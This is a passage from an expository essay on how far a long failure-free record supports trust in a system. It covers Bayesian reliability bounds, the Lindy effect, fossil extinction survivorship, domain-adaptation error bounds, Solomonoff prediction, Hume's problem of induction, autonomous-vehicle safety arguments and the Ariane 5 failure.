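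Much faster computers have since made far longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this helps but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the test program recognises every failure. They also correct readers who took their 1993 paper to set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and some systems are simple enough that they may have no faults at all.

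Later work makes the role of prior belief more explicit. An assessor can rarely state a probability for every possible failure rate, but may be 80% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, to use an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Many different priors are consistent with that belief. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the lowest chance of future operation without failure that any prior in such a collection would give. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies similar caution to the record itself. If it is unclear what kinds of failure occurred, the assessor uses the lowest confidence that any of the possibilities would give.

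All the formulas above assume that, for a given failure rate, one day's result doesn't affect the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts this. A long run of successes might then mean only that each test largely repeated the one before, as when a mild spring gives the forecaster 60 easy days in a row. In the worst case, more successes can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is low. This can't happen if the system might be free of faults, because a faultless system would also succeed every time.

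### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency for things with longer pasts to have longer futures. According to Nassim Taleb's *Antifragile*, a book that has been in print for 40 years should stay in print for another 40, and if it lasts ten more years, we should then expect another 50. Some people treat age itself as a sign of strength, and Taleb associates the effect with things that become stronger under stress. Ord shows that it can also arise among things that never get stronger, and even among things that are wearing out.

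Suppose each of many forecasting formulas has its own constant hazard rate, somewhere between zero and K, with all values in that range equally common. The share that survives to age t is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt),

which is very close to 1/(Kt) once Kt is large. If K is one failure per year, a tenth of the formulas last ten years and a twentieth last 20. Half of those that reach ten years therefore reach 20, and half of those that reach 20 reach 40. The median remaining life equals the age, as in the result of Littlewood and Strigini. (The mean is infinite, because of small chances of enormously long lives.)

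The formulas in this example don't improve over time. The fragile ones fail early, so a formula that still works after 20 years probably had a low hazard rate all along. The same calculation applies to a single formula whose hazard rate we don't know. As it keeps working, our estimate of its remaining life grows only because we have learnt more about it.

Ord then lets every item get worse with age. Suppose each formula's hazard rate is k × t, where t is its age, and k varies between formulas as before. The surviving share is now nearly proportional to 1/t², and the median remaining life is about 4 years at age 10 and about 8 at age 20. Each formula is twice as likely to fail in the next month at age 20 as at age 10, but the formulas that reach 20 have such low values of k that they still have longer left, on average, than those that reach 10.

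The effect disappears if hazard rates rise exponentially, as they do in human old age. It also fades if every item has some minimum hazard. If the formula's run has at least a 2% chance of ending each year, its median remaining length cannot exceed 35 years, however long it has already lasted.

An argument by the astrophysicist Richard Gott needs even less information. If we observe something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of that life, so its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. Ord reports that Gott applied this to the 44 plays running on Broadway on one day in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the predicted range. This is a weak test because the range is so wide. For a ten-year-old formula, it runs from three months to 390 years.

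Using age as the estimate of remaining life can also be right on average but useless in particular cases. If we estimated everyone's remaining life this way in every year of their lives, half of the estimates would be too high and half too low. Yet we would predict five more years for a child of five and 80 more for a person of 80. Once we have a table of human lifespans, we should use that instead.

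### Three ways to get a good record

A formula that has worked well for ten years may have been sound from the start. It may instead have improved because someone corrected it each time it went wrong. Or the utility may have started with 20 formulas and dropped each one that failed, until only this one was left. We can't tell from the record alone which of these happened, but how far we should trust the formula depends on it.

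If the formula was sound from the start and nobody has changed it, all ten years count as evidence about the formula now in use, and the calculations of Laplace and of Littlewood and Strigini apply directly.

A repair can introduce a new fault, so the run without failure starts at the last repair. A formula that someone rewrote last month has a one-month record, although its earlier history still gives some reason for confidence. Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total running time had grown nearly 12-fold, but the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Those that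 remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

If weaker formulas were dropped, the surviving one is probably better than the average of the original 20, but luck may also have helped it survive. The utility can check what happened to the others and whether anyone revised the survivor. Ord notes that repeated experiments on a single object would also show whether it is getting stronger or was robust all along.

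### Records picked out afterwards

Luck matters most when someone picks the best of many records after seeing the results. If forecasters guess high or low demand at random each day, about one in 1,024 will be right ten days in a row. Laplace's rule would give that forecaster an 11/12 (92%) chance of being right the next day, but the true chance is one half.

The rule goes wrong here because a uniform prior assumes that good forecasters are common. Suppose that, besides the 1,024 who guess, there is one skilled forecaster who is right 90% of the time. The skilled forecaster has a 35% chance of getting all ten days right, while each guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance. A forecaster with a perfect record then has only about a 26% chance of being the skilled one, and about a 60% chance of being right the next day.

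If half of all forecasters had this skill, the same ten correct calls would make it more than 99% likely that the forecaster who made them was skilled. The value of a record therefore depends on how common skill is among those who might have produced it, and the records of those who failed are good evidence of how common it is. A customer who sees only the winner's record, perhaps in an advertisement, doesn't have this evidence.

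Testing on new cases solves much of the problem. If the forecaster with the perfect record also gets the next ten days right, the probability that the forecaster has real skill rises from 26% to over 99%. The forecaster must be named before those ten days begin, for the same reason that a code must be fixed before the data arrive.

### When age adds nothing

A long record is informative only if we are uncertain about the hazard rate. Suppose we know from thousands of identical installations that the formula's weather feed breaks down on average once in 2,000 days, at random and regardless of age. The chance that it works for the next 1,000 days is e^(−0.5), or 61%, whether the feed is new or has already worked for 1,000 days.

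In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that in most of the cases he examined in the fossil record, the share of species or larger groups still surviving fell exponentially with age, which means that their risk of extinction stayed constant as they aged (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*). He proposed that a species that adapts gains no lasting safety, because its competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving and soon adapt to it. This is the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

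In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, Van Valen limited the law to groups of species with similar ways of life and noted that the risk of extinction differs from group to group. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, tested the law on individual species in the six largest orders of fossil mammals, including rodents, carnivores and primates, and found that it held.

Other evidence contradicts the law. *The Red Queen Revisited* (2008) found that in most intervals of the marine fossil record, older genera (groups of closely related species) had a lower risk of extinction. Nautilus' *What Does Evolutionary Age Have to Do with a Species' Extinction?* (2025) reports a similar result for species of sharks and rays. But Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, considers it unclear whether young species generally have a higher risk, and argues that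 the Red Queen hypothesis could accommodate such a pattern.

Ord's analysis shows how both findings could be true. Atoms of a single radioactive isotope have the same chance of decaying whatever their age. In a mixture of isotopes, the unstable ones disappear first, so the remaining atoms are increasingly the stable ones. Likewise, risk could be constant within each ecological group and still fall with age when researchers pool many groups.

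Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, tested how much of the pattern such weeding out could explain. In their simulation, every marine genus had a fixed toughness. At each extinction event, they multiplied each genus's toughness by a random luck factor, then removed the lowest-scoring genera until the number removed matched the number that actually died out. They adjusted only the strength of luck. The simulation accounted for 64% of the variation in how well genera of different ages survived, compared with 25% when luck played no part. At the best setting, 57% of the genera that died out were tough enough to survive but had bad luck.

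They then let toughness grow or decline steadily with age. The best fit had almost no change in toughness, and it was hardly better than the fit with constant toughness. This is good evidence that the fossil pattern does not require genera to get steadily tougher, but weaker evidence against toughening by stress, which might happen in bursts. Survival rates rose in jumps for genera that had lived through an earlier mass extinction. Tikhonov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the crisis removed the fragile genera, but a crisis that toughened its survivors could produce the same jumps.

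Another explanation is that surviving species become safer simply because they have spread. University of Kansas' *Scientists may have cracked the ‘aging process' in species* describes work by Saulsbury and colleagues on this theory, which assumes that similar species compete and that chance largely decides the outcome. A new species starts with a small population and is vulnerable to dying out early. If it survives and grows, its risk falls with age even though it is no better adapted than its rivals. Johnson objects that a good fit to extinction rates can't validate this theory, and the same caution applies to the simulation with fixed toughness, since different mechanisms can produce similar curves.

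In some crises, age has even been a disadvantage. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* found that a species' age had no effect on its extinction risk before 76 million years ago, but that older species were at higher risk during the decline that followed. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that the age of insect lineages also had no effect in stable periods, but strongly increased their extinction risk during the mass extinction about 252 million years ago. The paper suggests that the old lineages were adapted to the pre-crisis environment.

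## What happens to a compact model's guarantee when the environment changes?

The guarantee for a compact model covers only new cases from the source that produced the training data, so it no longer applies when that source changes. Similarly, the age of old insect lineages did not protect them once their environment changed.

### Where the proof fails

The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, in which a model's "true" miss rate is its miss rate in the source the sample came from. If next year's days come from a different source, the inequality doesn't apply to them. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives this as the reason the standard bound fails across environments.

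A model's shortness only makes it less likely that the model fitted the old data by chance. This doesn't ensure that it will keep working when the environment changes, because a model that fails after a change may have captured patterns that were real in the old data.

Suppose the forecaster records 16 yes-or-no facts about each day in one town. Each rule she considers uses one fact and forecasts high demand either when it is true or when it is false. Naming the fact takes four bits and the direction takes one, so every rule is five bits long. The town's factory has always closed at weekends and during school holidays, so the rules "high when the factory works" and "high when the schools are open" have always given the same forecast. Suppose neither rule misses in 365 days, which we again treat as independent. The limit for models without mistakes then puts both true miss rates below 1.8%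 with 95% confidence.

Then the factory moves all its work to days when the schools are closed, because electricity is cheaper then. The two rules now disagree every day. Demand is either high or low, so exactly one rule is right each day, and their miss rates add up to 100%. So at least one rule must miss at least half the time, although both had the same length, the same record and the same guarantee.

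### Adding the size of the change

The simplest repair is to add a term for how much the environment has changed. The total variation distance between two environments P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where A can be any event, meaning any set of combinations of input and outcome. The distance is 0 if the environments are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. "The model misses" is itself an event, so its probability can't change by more than this distance. The same holds for the average of any loss between 0 and 1:

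error in the new environment ≤ error in the old one + TV(P, Q).

For example, suppose 30% of a town's days are cold, both before and after most households install heat pumps. Before, a fifth of the cold days had high demand. Afterwards, four fifths do. On mild days nothing changes. The probabilities are:

| Kind of day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, high demand | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Cold, low demand | 0.24 | 0.06 |
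| Mild, high demand | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Mild, low demand | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The largest change in any event's probability is 0.18, for example for "cold, high demand", so the total variation distance is 0.18. A rule that always forecasts low demand missed on 13% of days before the change and misses on 31% after it, which is the most the bound allows. The bound covers the worst case, but a change can also make a model more accurate, as with the rule "high on cold days", whose error rate falls from 31% to 13%.

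A change in the environment adds the same amount to every model's error limit, whether the model is long or short. If the environment changes by 0.18, the forecaster's one-year limits on the true miss rate rise from 23% to 41% for the formula and from 54% to 72% for the tables. The formula still has the lower limit, but being short gives it no extra protection against the change.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) starts from a similar bound that separates changes in the inputs from changes in how outcomes depend on them. One of two drawbacks it points out is that nobody can reliably estimate the bound's measure of input change from samples without further assumptions. If the forecaster records temperature, humidity and wind precisely, two years of weather will share almost no exact combinations, even if the climate is the same.

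The other drawback is that the distance counts differences that don't matter. Suppose the old thermometer showed only even tenths of a degree and its replacement shows only odd tenths. A formula for demand would hardly be affected, but the two sets of readings have no values in common, so the distance is 1 and the bound is useless.

### Counting only the changes a model class can detect

To avoid both problems, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues consider only the differences that matter to some chosen class of models, H. For every model h in the class, apart from a small allowance for estimating from samples,

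e_new(h) ≤ e_old(h) + D + λ,

where e_old(h) and e_new(h) are the model's error rates in the two environments.

D is the largest change in how often any two models in the class disagree (half of the paper's HΔH-divergence). For example, the class might consist of rules of the form "high demand below t degrees". The rules with cut-offs at 0 °C and 5 °C disagree on days between those temperatures, so for this class D is the largest change in the share of days within any temperature range. If the share between 0 °C and 5 °C rises from 15% to 23%, and no other range changes by more, D is 0.08. Replacing the thermometer hardly changes the share in any range, so D stays close to zero.

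The forecaster can estimate D from weather records, without demand figures. She mixes old and new days and trains a classifier to tell them apart, allowing it to pick out only regions where two of her models disagree. If the best such classifier does no better than guessing, D is small. Finding the best one exactly would take too much computation for most model classes, so in practice people use an approximation.

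The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single model in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the class works well in both environments, so training on old data is unlikely to produce one that works well in the new environment.

The proof compares h with the model that achieves this smallest total, h*:

1. In the new environment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Its error is therefore at most the new error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there.
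2. Their rate of disagreement in the new environment is at most D higher than in the old one.
3. In the old environment, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their old errors.

Adding these up gives the old error of h, plus D, plus the old and new errors of h*, which together are λ.

Restricting the class to short models has two opposite effects on this bound. A smaller class has fewer pairs of models that could disagree, so D stays the same or falls. But it is also less likely to contain a model that works in both environments, so λ stays the same or rises.

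### Why λ needs outcomes from the new environment

One of the two error rates that make up λ is the error rate in the new environment, which can't be measured without knowing the actual outcomes there. In the heat pump example, suppose the class contains the four rules that depend only on whether a day is cold or mild. The share of cold days is the same before and after, so D is zero. If nothing else had changed, the best rule would be "always low", and λ would be 0.13 + 0.13 = 0.26. With the heat pumps, λ is 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.44. The weather records are identical in both cases, so the forecaster can't tell from them which value of λ applies.

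*ODD* (2025), a method for estimating a model's performance on new data whose outcomes are unknown, also has λ in its bound and has the same difficulty. The forecaster learns the true demand a day later, but by then she has already used the forecast.

Perhaps a cleverer learner could avoid the problem by studying the new inputs before choosing its model. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no learner can do so in general. They considered three assumptions:

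- The inputs are similar in the two environments, so D is small.
- Some model in the class works well in both, so λ is small.
- The chance of each outcome given the input stays the same, as in covariate shift.

Small D and small λ together are sufficient for learning, but neither is sufficient alone. If only one is small, then even under covariate shift, every learner that has no outcomes from the new environment will in some situations have at least a 50% chance of an error rate of at least one half, however much other data it has.

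The thermometer example shows why a small D is not enough. Suppose the old records contain only even tenths, and demand was low on every recorded day. Demand at odd tenths could then be always low or always high. Both possibilities satisfy covariate shift, because no exact reading occurs in both environments. In either case, D is close to zero and the learner receives the same data, so each forecast for a new day is right in one case and wrong in the other. The learner's error rates in the two cases therefore add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

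The factory and schools example shows why a small λ is not enough. One of the two rules is right both before and after the change, so λ is zero. But we can't tell which one from the old data, and the new inputs are the ones on which the rules disagree. Covariate shift also holds here, because a day when only the factory or only the schools are open never occurred before.

The forecaster can reject the thermometer case, in which demand depends on whether the last digit is odd, because she knows that demand changes smoothly with temperature. That knowledge is an additional assumption. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues state that their results hold only without further assumptions of this kind, and they ask researchers to formalise the ones that experts rely on. The problem can remain difficult even under strong assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner studied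 situations in which some rule from a small, known class makes no errors in the new environment. The number of examples a learner needs can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of these examples can be inputs without outcomes, which are easier to collect.

A common remedy for changed inputs is to give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. This can help or harm, and the available data may not show which. Suppose the forecaster allows only rules of the form "high demand above t degrees". In the old records, demand was high between 34 °C and 38 °C but low on the few hotter days, when businesses closed, so the best cut-off is 34 °C. If every day of the next summer is above 38 °C and she counts only the old days that hot, she will forecast low demand all summer. Her forecasts will all be right if businesses still close in such heat, and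 all wrong if they now stay open.

### Sharper bounds from 2026

The bound with D and λ is loose even when nothing changes. In the heat-pump example without the heat pumps, "always low" misses on 13% of days, but the bound is 0.13 + 0 + 0.26 = 0.39, three times as high. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed how to remove the old error from the sum and keep only λ, a version of D and a small allowance. The method changes the training goal to finding a model that disagrees with each model f in the class on the new inputs no more often than f missed on the old data. Since this also holds for h*, the new error can't exceed λ by more than the small allowance.

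With the heat pumps, this lowers the limit from 0.57 to 0.44. But a better guarantee doesn't always mean better forecasts. In this example, only one rule meets the new goal exactly, and it forecasts high demand at random on a fifth of cold days and a tenth of mild ones. It would be wrong on 22% of old days and 33% of new ones, while "always low" would be wrong on 13% and 31%.

Stavropoulos works in a framework where the learner may refuse to produce a model if the new inputs look too different. This helps guard against changes in the inputs, but the learner must accept when the inputs have not changed, so the heat pumps would not trigger a refusal. The guarantee still contains λ, which is unavoidable in the worst case.

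Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, deal with inputs outside the old range. If the old environment never reached 38 °C, the question of how demand at 38 °C has changed has no definite answer, and some earlier bounds rely on the answer. Chen and Xia instead match new cases with old ones that are as close as possible, and compare the outcomes within each pair. Roughly, the error can then grow by no more than

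(steepness of the model) × (average distance between paired inputs) + (average difference between paired outcomes),

when the loss is the absolute size of the forecast error. Suppose the formula's forecast changes by at most 2% of average demand per degree, new days are on average 3 degrees from their partners, and demand within pairs differs by 4%. The average error can then rise by at most 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 percentage points. A model's steepness matters in this bound, but its length doesn't. Chen and Xia can estimate all the terms from data, but they need outcomes from both environments, so the method measures a change that has already happened.

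### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory in the 1960s, described a theoretical predictor that seems to avoid these difficulties because it needs no fixed source. It uses every rule by which a computer could calculate the probability of the next observation from all the previous ones. Each rule starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The predictor takes a weighted average of the rules' forecasts, and a rule gains weight when it gives a high probability to what then happens.

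A change in the environment can be part of such a rule. "Gas heating until 2028, then heat pumps" is a single rule with a slightly longer program than "gas heating" alone. The only assumption is that the entire history, including its changes, follows some computable rule, which may involve chance. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), this assumption covers essentially any conceivable natural environment.

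Suppose the true rule has a program of K bits. It is one of the rules the predictor averages over, so the predictor gives every possible history at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true rule gives it. Since a probability corresponds to a code length, encoding a history with the predictor's forecasts takes at most K more bits than encoding it with the true rule, however long the history is.

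The limit on extra bits also limits the errors. For outcomes with two possible values, take the difference each day between the predictor's probability and the true rule's, and square it. As *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* reports, Solomonoff proved that the expected total of these squares over all time is at most

(K ln 2)/2.

If K is 1,000 bits, the total is at most 347. A probability that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so on average the predictor can be that far off on at most 1,386 days, however long it runs. A further change in the environment that takes 100 bits to describe raises the limit by about 35, which allows another 139 such days.

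These figures measure error only relative to the true rule. If that rule makes changes occur at random, even someone who knew it couldn't predict when they would happen. The guarantee also applies to a predictor that considers every possible rule and shifts weight between them. The forecaster's formula is a single rule, so it could stay wrong indefinitely after a change.

The bound also does not specify when the errors will occur. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that a predictor this general can have no useful guarantee about any particular moment. They analyse a sequence of l zeros followed only by ones. After the l zeros, the ideal predictor gives the switch to ones a probability of at most about 2^(−K(l)), where K(l) is the number of bits needed to describe l. For most values of l near a million, this is roughly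 one in a million or less, so the predictor gives almost all its probability to another zero. Describing the sequence takes little more than specifying l, so this one error accounts for nearly all the extra bits that the bound allows.

Chernov and colleagues also prove a bound on the errors made after the first l observations. It depends on the number of bits needed to describe the true rule given those observations, plus the bits needed to describe l. The observations lower the bound only if they contain information about what comes next. If they contain no information about a coming change, the full description length of that change still counts towards the bound.

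Nobody can build this predictor, because no computer can calculate its forecasts exactly. It would have to find every program whose output matches the history, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually match it. A computer can approach the weights from below by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close it has come. For the same reason, there is no general method for calculating K, so the forecaster couldn't work out the limit for her own towns.

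No computer program can provide the same guarantee. For any computable predictor, there is a history in which the demand level it considers less likely occurs every day. A computer can generate this history by running the predictor, so the history follows a computable rule, yet the predictor never gives the level that occurs a probability above one half.

### Hume's problem of induction

All these guarantees assume something about how the future relates to the past, whether it is a fixed source, a small λ or a computable history. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that no such assumption can be proved from experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he held that if reason were the basis for such predictions, it would need the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic can't prove this premise, because there is no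 contradiction in a future unlike the past. Experience can't prove it either, because inferring that nature will stay regular from its regularity so far already assumes the premise. If the forecaster has ten years of records in which the towns' response to cold weather never changed, and concludes from these alone that it can't change in the eleventh year, she is assuming what she set out to prove.

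## How much of a long record carries over to new conditions?

People who move a working system to new conditions often know something about how these differ from the old ones. They may know that a vehicle will drive through more snow, or that a rocket will accelerate faster. Although nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past, these people can sometimes use what they know to work out how much of the old record still applies.

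### Easy miles and hard miles

A system's operating conditions are the kinds of situation it meets, with the frequency of each. Its overall failure rate depends on these as well as on the system itself:

failure rate = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + …,

where t₁ is the share of time or distance in the first kind of situation, q₁ is the failure rate there, and so on.

Suppose a driverless vehicle fails on average once in 10 million easy miles and once in 10,000 hard ones, such as miles in heavy snow. If 0.1% of its miles are hard, its failure rate per mile is

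0.999 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/5,000,000.

It then has a chance of e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of driving a million miles without a failure.

Now the operator moves the vehicle to a place where half its miles are hard. The vehicle hasn't changed, but it fails about once in 20,000 miles, roughly 250 times as often as before. Someone who knew only about the million failure-free miles might apply Littlewood and Strigini's survival formula and get a 98% chance of another 20,000 miles without failure, when the true chance is 37%.

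Only about 1,000 of the million miles were hard, and a vehicle with this failure rate has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 hard miles without failing. The record is therefore no better evidence about hard miles than a test of 1,000 hard miles would be. It gives 95% confidence only that the vehicle fails less than once in about 330 hard miles.

The bound that adds the total variation distance is also too loose to be useful. The distance between the two mixes is 0.499, so the bound allows a failure every two miles, about 10,000 times the actual rate. An operator who has logged easy and hard miles separately can get a much better estimate by putting the new shares into the formula, as long as the failure rate in each kind of situation stays the same. The calculation also shows that more testing is needed only on hard miles here.

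Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, points out that a target for average risk can lead developers to focus on common driving conditions. Reducing risk in rare conditions does little to lower the average. This focus is reasonable while the mix of conditions stays stable, but a change in the mix can invalidate the safety claim. The same can happen with AI agents when test conditions differ from conditions of use.

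Vehicle developers limit the problem by defining an "operational design domain", the set of conditions for which they claim safety. An accident outside the domain doesn't count against the claim. The vehicle is supposed to detect that it has left the domain and stop safely, but it can fail at either step. Even within the domain, the mix of easy and hard miles can change.

### The loss of Ariane 5

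The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of them, one active and one as a backup, with identical hardware and software.

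The fault was in a function that aligns the unit before launch and serves no purpose after liftoff. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so they could restart the countdown quickly after a late interruption. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Board presumed that people were reluctant to change something that had worked well.

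The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause an error in such conversions. They protected four but left this one and two others unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

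Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large for the format. The backup unit shut down, and the active one did the same a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered off course and broke up about two seconds later.

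Ariane 4's flight path kept the number well below the limit. Software with or without the fault would therefore have produced the same record on Ariane 4, so no number of successful flights could have told them apart. In terms of the vehicle example, Ariane 4's record contained no hard miles, and Ariane 5's flight path made the failure certain.

The backup didn't help because it ran the same software on the same input. According to the Board, the designers had thought mainly about random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. The unit's specification left out Ariane 5's flight path, and nobody tested the unit under those flight conditions. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the software in a simulation with the real flight data. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the corrections that followed, including simulating real flight paths and switching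 off the alignment function after lift-off.

### Does any change cancel the old evidence?

One cautious response is to start the record again after every change. Standard statistical methods require this because they treat past and future operation as samples from the same process. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, cite the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They accept that a small change can ruin reliability, but consider this rare. They think the old record remains relevant, though less so, and that it is difficult to calculate how much less.

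They use conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the lowest confidence possible under any prior consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. Salako and Muhammad's calculations do the same.

Suppose the assessor wants to show that a vehicle causes fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the rate of human drivers in the United States. The developers aimed for a rate 100 times lower, and the assessor is 90% confident that they achieved it. The worst prior that fits this belief puts 90% of the probability exactly at the developers' goal and 10% just above the human rate. After n miles without a fatal accident, the odds that the vehicle is safe enough are

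9 × e^(0.0099 × n/1,000,000).

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 75 million miles.

Now suppose the vehicle has driven only in City A and the company wants to use it in City B. For each city, the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle meets the developers' goal there. She is also 95% confident that it is no more dangerous in B than in A, perhaps because the roads are similar or easier. How much should safe miles in A raise her confidence about B?

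In the worst prior that fits these beliefs, there are only four possibilities. By Salako and colleagues' formula, their probabilities change as follows as the vehicle drives in City A without a fatal accident:

| Fatal accidents per mile in A | Fatal accidents per mile in B | Before any driving | After 1,000 miles | After 460 million miles | After 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
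| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 85% | 89.5% | 94.1% | 86.2% |
| just above 10⁻⁸ | just above 10⁻⁸ | 5% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | just above 10⁻⁸ | 5% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 13.8% |

The vehicle is safe enough in B in the first two rows, so the assessor's confidence that it is safe enough there starts at 90%, dips to 89.5%, rises to 94.1% and then falls to 86.2%. After 100 billion miles, that confidence would be below 0.1%.

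### Why more good evidence can lower confidence

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain both falls in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. Part of the initial 90% came from the absurd possibility that the vehicle has an accident on every mile in A but is excellent in B. A single safe mile in A rules this out, which causes the first fall. Further driving then rules out the third row, in which the vehicle is too dangerous in both cities, and confidence rises.

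After billions of miles, the record starts to distinguish a very safe vehicle from an almost perfect one. A vehicle with a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ has only a 37% chance of driving 10 billion miles without a fatal accident, while one with a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ is almost certain to do so. Probability therefore moves to the last row, in which the vehicle is almost perfect in A but too dangerous in B. The assessor's belief that B is probably no worse than A allows this, because it leaves a 5% chance that B is worse, and the worst prior puts that 5% where the vehicle is safest in A.

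This is less strange if the belief comes from a general comparison. Suppose that software from a new development method is usually more reliable than software from an old one. If one old program turns out to be extraordinarily reliable, its replacement becomes less likely to match it. But the comparison gives no reason to think the replacement would be dangerous. The falling figure is a lower limit on confidence, not a best estimate, and it shows that the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out a case she probably considers far-fetched.

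Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues remove the effect with a stronger assumption, "unconditional improvement", which requires the assessor to be 95% confident that B is no worse than A *whatever A's true failure rate is*. The 5% chance that B is worse can then no longer be confined to cases where A is almost perfect, because even in those cases B must have a 95% probability of being at least as good.

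With this assumption, more safe miles in A raised the worst-case confidence steadily in Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues' numerical example. They also proved what it approaches as the record in A grows without limit. If the vehicle has also driven n safe miles in B, the limit is

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ),

where φ is the confidence in improvement, ε is the developers' goal and p is the rate the assessor wants to rule out. With the numbers above, it is 95% before the vehicle has driven at all in B, compared with 90% for someone who ignores A. Reaching 99% then takes about 167 million safe miles in B instead of 242 million.

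Before any driving in B, this worst-case confidence can't exceed φ, however long the record in A is. The remaining 5% is doubt about whether the change was an improvement, which more driving in A can't resolve.

The assumption is easiest to justify when the change can only remove failures. For example, engineers might add an independent monitor that can stop the vehicle but can't otherwise affect it. The new version should then fail only in situations where the old one did. Moving from harder to easier conditions can also justify the assumption. If half of a vehicle's test miles are hard but only 0.1% of its miles in use are, its overall failure rate should fall, whatever the separate rates for hard and easy miles, as long as the rate for hard miles is higher. Salako and colleagues suggest basing φ on how often similar arguments have proved wrong in the past.

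Ariane 5 would not have met this condition, because its flight path was more demanding for the software than Ariane 4's. Many vehicle software updates would not meet it either. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that improving a vehicle's performance doesn't necessarily make it safer.

### When an accident-free test makes the prediction worse

These calculations use one failure rate for each city, so they don't show whether the miles in A were easy or hard. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, gives each kind of condition its own failure rate and also treats the mix of conditions as uncertain. In one of the paper's invented examples, five vehicles each drive 100 miles without an accident. The table gives the expected share of miles in each of five conditions, and the expected accidents per 1,000 miles, before and after this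 driving:

| Condition | Share before | Miles driven | Share after | Accidents before | Accidents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 127 | 22.8% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 123 | 22.2% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 109 | 24.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 76 | 17.7% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
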